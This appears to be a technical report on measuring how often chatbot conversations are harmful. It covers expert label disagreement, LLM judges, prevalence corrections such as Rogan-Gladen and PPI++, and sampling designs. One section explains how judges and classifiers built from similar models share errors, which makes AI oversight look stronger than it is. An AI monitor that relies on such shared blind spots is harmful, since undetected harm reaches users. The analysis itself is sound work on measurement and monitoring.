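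Despite the low correlations, it may have been possible to bring the ratings closer together. Only three psychiatrists rated the replies, and each rated a reply just once, so the study can't separate differences between psychiatrists from inconsistency within one person's ratings. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close. The psychiatrists genuinely disagreed about the chatbot's limits, but the company can settle this for labelling purposes by deciding whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI.

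Whether to resolve a disagreement between labellers depends on what the label means. If it means "this reply follows version 3 of our policy", the company needs one answer, and an adjudicator can supply it. If it means "this reply is good for the user", forcing a single answer may hide a serious clinical dispute. The company can keep every expert's rating alongside the final policy label. If experts unanimously fail 60 of 1,000 replies and disagree about another 40, the company can report a failure rate of 6% to 10%. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending cases that divide experts to human review or having the chatbot respond more cautiously.

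### Showing labellers a model's answer

Some teams show labellers a model's suggested answer to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled themes in community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination. The suggestions did not make them faster, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the added time. The suggestions did make them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model also scored significantly higher when it was tested against these labels.

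*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) illustrates the risk. It tests how well models recognise unsafe conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. One person labelled 2,123 conversations that Reddit users had posted as screenshots, choosing among eight kinds of harm and "no harm". Twenty models labelled the same conversations, and the kappa between the person's labels and the models' most common answer was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels with the models' predictions as a reference, and the revised labels became the correct answers. The best of the same 20 models reached about 86% accuracy against those answers.

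Some of the changes probably corrected real mistakes. But each time the annotator adopted the models' answer, the models that had given it scored higher. Suppose a person and a model agree on 700 of 1,000 conversations, and the person changes half of the other 300 labels to match the model. The model's measured accuracy rises from 70% to 85% without any change to the model. Ren and colleagues do not report how many labels changed, so readers can't tell how much this affected the scores. No second annotator checked the labels independently.

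Models can still help annotators find what they have missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw a model's answer only after recording their own. An expert later settled disagreements, and the model found some examples that people had overlooked. A company can follow the same order, save the first label permanently, and send disagreements to an adjudicator who does not know which answer came from the model. The adjudicator should also check some cases where the person and the model agreed, since both may be wrong.

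### Protecting the reviewers

Reading about suicide, abuse and violence for hours a day can distress reviewers. In the running example, each of the 48 reviewers reads about 17 harmful conversations a day. Double labelling, adjudication and harmful test conversations increase the total exposure, which is a reason to use them only where they improve a decision or a measurement.

Automation may not protect the remaining reviewers from distressing material. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* claims that leaving high-confidence cases to the model reduces annotators' exposure, which is plausible if the model handles clearly harmful cases. But if it only clears 3,000 harmless flags a day, a smaller team of 23 could read the remaining 2,795, and each reviewer would see about 34 harmful conversations a day instead of 17.

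The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study had access to their employer's usual mental health support. The study tested how reliable their ratings were, so it can't show whether the support helped. It also involved only 90 simulated conversations, while reviewers of a deployed chatbot read about real people every day.

Sensible precautions include limiting the hours spent on severe cases, rotating reviewers to milder work, warning them what a conversation contains, and letting them stop reading once the label is clear. Reviewers should be able to leave a queue without losing pay and talk to a counsellor who does not report to their manager. Speed targets should not discourage them from taking breaks.

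The company can test whether these measures work by introducing a measure in one team before another and surveying reviewers anonymously about distress and sleep, starting before it changes anything. With only 24 people in each group, the comparison would detect only a large effect. The company should not wait for that evidence before offering protections that are easy to provide, such as the right to leave a queue.

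## Using a language model as a labeller

People would need 50,000 hours to read all 1,000,000 daily conversations in the running example, at three minutes each. An LLM judge avoids most of that work. It receives the labelling rules and a conversation, and returns a label, usually with a short reason and a confidence level. When a rule changes, the company edits the prompt and tests it again.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. The model produced labels about 15 times faster than human review alone, at less than a tenth of the cost. It labels over a million items a day, so Pinterest can update figures daily that it used to produce monthly or quarterly. These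 are Pinterest's own figures for images and short videos, and a long conversation would cost more to label.

### Admitting a judge

Pinterest tests each judge (a combination of model and prompt) on a golden dataset before relying on its labels. It also compares the judge's prevalence estimate with one from the majority votes of three people, and launches the measurement only if the differences are within limits set for that policy. After the launch, people recheck a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the judge in case the model or the content has changed.

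Labelling accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. On one policy, Dobi and colleagues tested newer models than those in Pinterest's earlier study and compared them with a single non-expert reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4.0 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, but its false positive rate was also 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14.0 points lower than the reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower. A majority of three human reviewers had higher informedness (recall minus the false positive rate) than any of the models. On a second policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the three-person majority.

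Dobi and colleagues conclude that the judge performs on par with human review. This conclusion is reasonable if human review means one non-expert, but it doesn't show that the judge can measure a rare harm. To show that, the company also has to check the judge's false positive rate on random traffic.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and its 46.3%

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and use as judges. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. A conventional classifier, by contrast, has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

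OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model applied several policies at once. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal judge.

The 46.3% score comes from a strict test, in which an answer counts as correct only if the model's labels match the golden dataset under every policy. If errors were independent, a model could get this score by being right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, or 85.7% of the time on each of five. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into accuracy on a single policy. The score also doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms, and a company needs to know the rate of each before using the judge to measure prevalence.

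Both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9% on a public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and expensive to run on all content. It uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner model assesses. This saves money in enforcement, but a measurement made this way would leave out whatever the smaller classifiers miss. OpenAI also notes that the gpt-oss-safeguard models' reasoning can contain invented content, including misstatements of the policy, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

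Newer results suggest that following a detailed policy is still difficult. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies averaging about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts. The scoring is also strict, because a model that was 97% accurate on each of 20 rules would score only 54% if its errors were independent. The fall is more worrying than the starting score, because a self-harm policy depends on exceptions for fiction and past events. Zhang and colleagues found that organising the policy more clearly helped.

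*SafePyramid* also covers gpt-oss-safeguard's general approach, but *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which combines four public datasets, makes it easier to compare with other safety models. It describes the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and a version of Llama Guard as conservative, missing up to 75% of unsafe content. The best of its 14 models had a recall of 84%. A judge that follows a written policy can match a dataset's labels only if its policy matches the definitions behind them, so a company may see a different miss rate under its own rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) has since added ready-made policies for teenage users, which a company would also need to test on its own golden dataset.

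### How a judge's errors distort the measured rate

A judge flags some of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags some of the harmless ones. The rate it reports is therefore:

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the judge in the running example has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. In total it flags 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true rate of harm.

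When a harm is rare, the judge's false positive rate affects the measured rate far more than its recall does. Raising this judge's recall to 100% would make the measured rate slightly less accurate, at 0.60%. Cutting its false positive rate to 0.1% would lower the measured rate to 0.19%, which is still nearly double the true rate. Missed cases matter more when prevalence is higher. This judge's false positives and missed cases would cancel out if 4.8% of conversations were harmful, and above that the measured rate would be too low.

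False positives also hide change. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only from 0.59% to 0.68%.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005), or 0.1%. This equals the true rate only because we know the judge's error rates exactly. The next table shows what happens if the company gets one of those rates slightly wrong.

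| What the company believes about the judge | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.5% false positive rate (correct) | 0.10% |
| 80% recall, 0.5% false positive rate | 0.11% |
| 90% recall, 0.55% false positive rate | 0.04% |
| 90% recall, 0.6% false positive rate | −0.01% |

A ten-point error in recall barely changes the estimate of harm, but an error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate cuts it by more than half. Assuming a false positive rate of 0.6% gives a negative estimate, which is impossible, so the company can tell that something is wrong. The smaller error is harder to notice because it gives a plausible estimate of 0.04%.

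### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It accounts for chance both in the conversations the judge labels and in the calibration set, the human-labelled conversations used to estimate its errors. The variance is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₀ + θ² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

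Here *p* is the measured rate, θ the corrected prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The judge labels *n* conversations, and the calibration set has *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect judgement to each group, harmless and harmful, in the calibration set, so that a judge that makes no errors on a small sample does not appear perfect.

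They tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates.

The formula also shows why a golden dataset is too small for correcting prevalence. With 160 harmful and 320 harmless examples, the running example's corrected prevalence would be 0.1%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points, even if the judge labelled a million conversations. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 320 harmless examples.

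Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing the ratio of harmless to harmful examples that gives the shortest interval. Their shortcut for this ratio is (1 ÷ *p* − 1) × √(*f* ÷ (1 − *r*)), which gives about 38 harmless examples for each harmful one here. But the shortcut relies on the measured rate being close to the true rate, and minimising the full formula instead gives about 235 to one. Either way, most of the labelled conversations should be harmless, and Pinterest plans its validation budgets accordingly.

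The harmless examples also have to resemble live traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if harm is more common in the calibration set than in the traffic, provided the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless conversations are each the same in both. A golden dataset full of harmless conversations that look harmful breaks that condition, so the company would subtract too many false positives and report too little harm. Pinterest avoids this by estimating the judge's errors on conversations drawn in the same way as its main sample.

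### Alternatives to the Rogan-Gladen correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's overall rate without estimating recall and the false positive rate separately. People label a random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the company subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 59 of 10,000 sampled conversations and people find that 10 of the 10,000 are harmful. The judge's rate is 0.49 percentage points too high in the sample. If its overall rate is also 0.59%, the corrected rate is 0.10%.

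A refinement called PPI++ starts with the rate that people found and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the human-labelled sample)

If the judge flagged unusually many conversations in the human-labelled sample, that sample probably contained more harm than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is uninformative, λ is zero and the estimate from the human labels is unchanged.

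*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods mathematically, in simulations and on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ was as precise as any standard method can be in large samples, followed by PPI and then Rogan-Gladen. When people labelled a tenth of the preference data, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

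Their simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, which excludes rare harms. The table below applies the papers' variance formulas to two cases. In the first, people label 100,000 random conversations for a harm with 0.1% prevalence, using the judge from the running example. In the second, people label 1,000 random conversations for sycophancy with 10% prevalence, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In both, the judge labels enough conversations that its own sampling error is negligible.

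| Method | Margin of error, rare harm | Margin of error, common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.020 points | 1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.049 points | 1.7 points |
| PPI | 0.044 points | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.018 points | 1.2 points |

For sycophancy, all three methods improve on human labels alone, and PPI++ cuts the margin by a third. For the rare harm, Rogan-Gladen and PPI more than double the margin, so the company would do better to use human labels alone than either method. PPI++ narrows the margin by only 7%. Rogan-Gladen would be worthwhile at 0.1% prevalence only if the judge's false positive rate fell below about 0.07%.

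Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They tested seven judges on people's preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. None was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than an estimate from human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

A drawback of PPI++ is that its human-labelled conversations must be a random sample of the traffic the company wants to measure. Rogan-Gladen can reuse a calibration set whose share of harmful cases differs from that of the traffic, so it is useful when few randomly sampled conversations have been labelled and the behaviour is common.

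### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

A company can estimate the judge's errors once and use that estimate to correct the results for every chatbot version. This requires fewer human labels, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each version's replies.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot's replies warmer, and the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6% because it mislabels some warm replies as harmful. The true rate of harmful replies stays at 0.1%. If the company corrects the new results with the old false positive rate, it will report a rate of 0.21% and wrongly conclude that the update roughly doubled the rate of harmful replies.

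*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger error in a test with real models. Two judges assessed Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With one judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw results and 33.0 points less accurate after a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared calibration. The 95% interval for the corrected difference, from 19.4 to 49.3 points less accurate, was entirely on the wrong side of zero. With the other judge, Gemma appeared 21.8 points less accurate after correction.

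The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The first judge's informedness was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Rogan-Gladen divides by informedness, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, roughly three times the true difference.

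Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's informedness for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share calibration between the models, but sharing can mislead even without one. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration rated Gemma significantly worse than the other model when the two were almost equally accurate. A company that wants to know whether a new chatbot is safer than the old one should therefore have people label random conversations from both.

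### When to correct, and when to rely on people

Pinterest normally reports the judge's raw rate and monitors the judge's errors. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the measurement is meant to detect.

For a behaviour with 10% prevalence, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would report 9.45%. The false positive rate is about a twentieth of that, so the raw rate is good enough for routine monitoring, as long as the company publishes the judge's error rates beside it. With a 5% false positive rate, the judge would report 13.5%, and the company should correct the figure, preferably with PPI++ if it has random human labels. The first part of Pinterest's rule does not detect low recall. A judge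 with 60% recall and no false positives would report 6%, so the comparison with human reviewers is just as necessary.

In the running example, the false positive rate is 85% of the measured rate. Under Pinterest's rule, the measured rate should be corrected, but the table of margins shows that a correction would be less precise than the human labels it relies on. For a harm this rare, the published figure should count only conversations that people have confirmed.

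The judge can still save people most of the reading. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 590, which people could check in 30 hours instead of the 5,000 needed to read the whole sample. They would confirm about 90 as harmful, and dividing by the judge's 90% recall gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations, or 0.1% of the sample. The margin of error would be about 0.02 percentage points, roughly the same as if people had read everything. This works only if the judge's recall is known for the kinds of harm that occur in live traffic, which the company has to check by sampling conversations the judge did not flag.

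People should do all the labelling when the definition is new, when nobody has tested the judge in the language concerned, or when the judge's informedness is low. They should also do it when the question is small. For example, 1,000 labels are enough for a one-off estimate of how often a common behaviour occurs, and they take about 50 hours. Human labels need adjudication because the same formula applies to people. A single labeller with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate would report a harm with a true rate of 0.1% as 2.1%.

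### When the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes

A company often builds its judge and its safety classifier from similar models. If both misclassify the same slang or miss the same indirect hints about suicide, the judge's labels will confirm the classifier's mistakes.

In the running example, the classifier catches 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations and the judge finds 900. If their errors are independent, the classifier will have caught about 80% of those 900, which matches its true recall. But if the judge's 100 misses are all among the classifier's 200, the classifier will appear to have caught 800 of 900, or 89%. Shared false alarms can similarly inflate precision. If the judge agreed with all 800 of the classifier's correct flags and 1,000 of its 4,995 false ones, precision would appear to be 31% instead of 13.8%.

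Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a judge from another company should help, but it won't make the errors independent.

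Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. At Pinterest, taking the majority of three model votes similarly avoided some individual errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had higher informedness on both policies. Adding a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper type of judge and found that LLM judges also made nearly all of the errors it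 made confidently.

The company can use its golden dataset to test whether the classifier and the judge make the same errors. If the classifier misses 32 of 160 harmful examples and the judge misses 16, both should miss about three of the same examples if their errors are independent. If they both miss the same 12, the judge's labels will overstate the classifier's recall. Experts should then read those 12 to see what they have in common, and people should label a random sample of the conversations that both systems label harmless.

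## Estimating how common a harm is and how much is missed

To measure a classifier's precision, reviewers only have to read a random sample of its flags and count how many are right. Meta uses a similar method for its enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, as its *Precision metric* explains. Recall is harder to measure because reviewers have to search for harm in unflagged conversations.

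Some published figures look like recall but leave out harm that the company never found. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech posts it removed, its systems had found more than 97% before anyone reported them, up from 23.6% when it began publishing figures on hate speech. Suppose that in the running example, users report 20 of the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. The company now knows of 820 harmful conversations, and the classifier found 97.6% of them first, though its recall is still 80%. Facebook acknowledged that its figure did not show what its systems missed, and called prevalence its most important metric.

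Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views of content, whether or not anyone has flagged the content. According to Facebook (2019), the estimate therefore includes content that Facebook found too late, misjudged or never noticed. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views.

A chatbot's reply usually has a single reader, so a company can sample conversations directly. However, someone with 50 conversations a week is ten times as likely to be sampled as someone with five. To estimate the share of users affected, the company should first draw users at random and then read conversations from each.

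### When reviewers find nothing

To calculate recall, the company needs to know how many harmful conversations the classifier flags and how many it misses. In the running example, it flags 800 harmful conversations a day. The calculations below treat that number as exact, although with 200 labelled flags, the company would know only that it was between about 600 and 1,100.

If reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm, the true rate of harm in unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. This limit of 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three, also applied to the nuclear classifier's false alarms. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* harmless cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a clean sample would be unlikely at any higher rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch,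 Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a run of operations without complications.

If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, the upper limit on the rate of missed harm is 0.3%. Across all 994,205 unflagged conversations, that allows about 2,980 missed cases a day. The classifier caught 800, so its recall could be as low as 800 ÷ 3,780, or 21%. The true number of missed cases in the example is 200, and reviewers who read 1,000 conversations would find none 82% of the time. If the classifier had missed 800 cases, and so caught only half of all harm, they would still find none 45% of the time.

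| Random unflagged conversations | Reading time | Missed cases expected | What a typical result shows about recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.2 | None found: at least 21% |
| 10,000 | 500 hours | 2 | Two found: 53% to 97% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 hours | 20 | Twenty found: 72% to 87% |

The company can read 1,000 conversations a day for 100 days and get the same precision as reading 100,000 at once, as long as the classifier, the threshold and the definition of harm stay the same and the traffic doesn't change much.

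Content platforms have the same difficulty. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that when people very rarely see a type of violation, Meta can estimate only an upper limit on its prevalence. This limit can show that a harm is rare, but not that a classifier catches most of it, because a rare harm can still go almost entirely undetected.

### Choosing which conversations to read

In simple random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The results are easy to interpret, and one sample can be used to estimate the rates of any number of harms. But when harm is rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations.

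Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and takes a random sample from each. The company multiplies each group's rate of harm by that group's share of traffic and adds up the results. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, an assessment of how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, explains the benefit with an example of an opinion poll. In a group that makes up 90% of the population, 5% support a proposal, and in the other 10% of the population, 50% support it, so overall support is 9.5%. A random sample of 200 people should contain about 20 from the smaller group but could easily contain 16 or 25, which makes the estimate less stable. Sampling exactly 159 people from the larger group and 41 from the smaller, the best split for this example, would reduce the margin of error from 4.1 to 3.4 percentage points.

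For a chatbot, the classifier's own score is an obvious way to form groups. The lower threshold in the running example, which catches 95% of harm, divides the unflagged conversations into two:

- 25,125 conversations score just below the threshold in use, and 150 of them are harmful, or about one in 168.
- 969,080 conversations have low scores, and 50 of them are harmful, or about one in 19,400.

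The next table shows three ways to divide 10,000 readings between these groups. The last column uses the rule of three, since reviewers will most likely find no harm among the low scores.

| Readings near the threshold | Readings among low scores | Missed cases near the threshold | Missed cases among low scores, if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 150 ± 29 | Unknown |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 150 ± 48 | Up to about 580 |
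| 1,000 | 9,000 | 150 ± 118 | Up to about 320 |

Reading near the threshold gives a good estimate of how much harm the classifier narrowly missed, which helps in deciding whether to lower the threshold. It gives almost no information about harm the classifier didn't recognise at all. With an even split, the low-scoring group could still contain 580 cases, so recall could be as low as about 52%, which is no better than the limit from 10,000 purely random readings.

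Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each conversation its own probability of selection, usually a higher one if its score is higher. To correct for the unequal probabilities, the company weights each sampled conversation by one divided by its probability of selection. The same weighting works for strata of different sizes. With the even split, reviewers read about one in five conversations near the threshold, so each harmful one they find there counts as about five. They read one in 194 of the low-scoring conversations, so each harmful one there counts as 194.

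These weights give the right answer on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Here the true number of missed cases is 200. Near the threshold, reviewers will find about 30 harmful conversations, which stand for about 150. Among the low scores, they will find none 77% of the time, and the estimate of all missed cases will be about 150. About 20% of the time they will find one, and the estimate will be about 344.

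The usual margin of error can hide this problem. If reviewers find no harm among the low scores, the standard formula assumes the whole group is harmless and gives a range of roughly 102 to 198, which ends just below the true number. The company should always report the upper limit on harm in the low-scoring group next to the estimate.

Forgetting the weights would be a worse mistake. The 30 harmful conversations are 0.3% of the 10,000 that reviewers read, but only 0.02% of all unflagged conversations are harmful. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's real conversations over time, avoids this mistake by calculating rates for ordinary traffic only from 1,169 messages drawn without regard to what the benchmark tests. It leaves out 364 others found through a targeted search, because a rate based on both sets would not accurately describe either population.

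### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year, across several policies. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe gives each image or video a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the draw. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to enter the sample. The small constant ε gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. Pinterest gives items without a score, such as new uploads, a typical one so they aren't left out.

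A language model then labels the sample, and Pinterest monitors its errors as the previous section described. The final estimate divides by the selection probability, *p*, to undo the uneven sampling:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (views ÷ *p*)

The estimate uses the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, with each item labelled 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else. The safety models' scores affect which items enter the sample but are never used as labels, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A chatbot company could use the same formula by counting each conversation as one view.

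The cost appears when the classifier has given a low score to something harmful. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, a harmful conversation with a score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. A few such cases can dominate the estimate. Pinterest therefore reports the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

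effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The weights are those used in the estimate, views ÷ *p*. If 99 conversations have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² ÷ 10,099, or about four. The company's 100 labels therefore give only about as much precision as four equally weighted ones.

Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly sampling should favour high scores, which is set by γ, in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. Each trial labelled 10,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower still, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because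 the effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the labels. They recommend using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

In production, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policies. Using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how precise the estimates are for its rarest harms.

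The simulation may also be an easier test of the method than a chatbot would be, because nearly all its harmful items have high scores. Under the distribution it uses, fewer than one in 5,000 harmful items would score below 0.2, so there is hardly any low-scoring harm to find. In a second test with much worse scores, about 8% of harmful items would fall below 0.2. The estimates remained unbiased, but the confidence interval was 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed, which is why Pinterest also tracks the number of violations it finds. A chatbot company should also track how many of those violations had low scores.

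Pinterest can calculate prevalence by country, age of content and part of the site from one daily sample, because it records how each sampled item's views divide among these categories. A chatbot company could do the same for language or product, though its sample may contain no examples of a rare harm in a less common language.

### Combining strata and scores

Stratified sampling helps little if harm is about equally common in every stratum, and importance sampling can do worse than simple random sampling if the scores it relies on are misleading. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two. Their method allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, it samples more heavily from cases whose scores suggest an error, then uses weights to correct for this.

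The method was tested on six datasets by repeatedly drawing samples and measuring how far each estimate of the classifier's error rate was from the true rate. The table shows the efficiency of each method compared with simple random sampling. A value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

| Classification task | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
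|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Unnamed private dataset | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Unnamed private dataset | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The private dataset is the most relevant to a chatbot because it is large and its classifier is wrong in only 0.44% of cases. With the combined method, 500 labels were equivalent to about 3,160 random ones. But at 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better. On another set of handwritten digits, it did much better (3.44 against 2.20). Some of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the simulations. For some of these tasks, there is strong evidence that using scores reduces the number of labels needed, but the extra benefit of strata is less certain.

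The table shows examples chosen from a larger set of experiments, which tried different strata and different strengths of preference for high scores. A company has to choose these settings before it has many labels, so its results may be worse, though it could improve the settings as labels come in. On MNIST, an adaptive method that used early labels to decide what to sample next reached an efficiency of 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider such methods harder to run when labels arrive in a single batch, but a company that labels conversations every day could adjust its sampling each week.

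To estimate missed harm with the combined method, the company should sample only unflagged conversations and count only missed harm, which the method allows. The experiments estimate all errors together, but in the running example 4,995 of the classifier's 5,195 daily errors are false alarms, so a sample designed to find errors of any kind would mostly find false alarms.

The strata should not be score bands, because each stratum receives labels in proportion to its size. With score bands, 9,747 of 10,000 labels would go to the low-scoring group and only 253 to the conversations near the threshold. It would be better to define strata by language or chatbot version and use the scores within each one.

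### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

Both methods still require searching through low-scoring conversations. An LLM judge can do most of the reading, but people also have to read some that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged.

The audit in *Beyond Simulations* used both steps. It examined Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the study's six authors work for the company, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

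Ash's two safeguards are the chatbot's own replies and the classifier that displays a crisis banner. The classifier first uses a model designed to catch as many cases as possible, and a language model then checks the flagged cases.

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. Whenever the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

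| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read the rest | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash itself offered crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Neither Ash nor the banner offered them | 3 | 0 | 3 |

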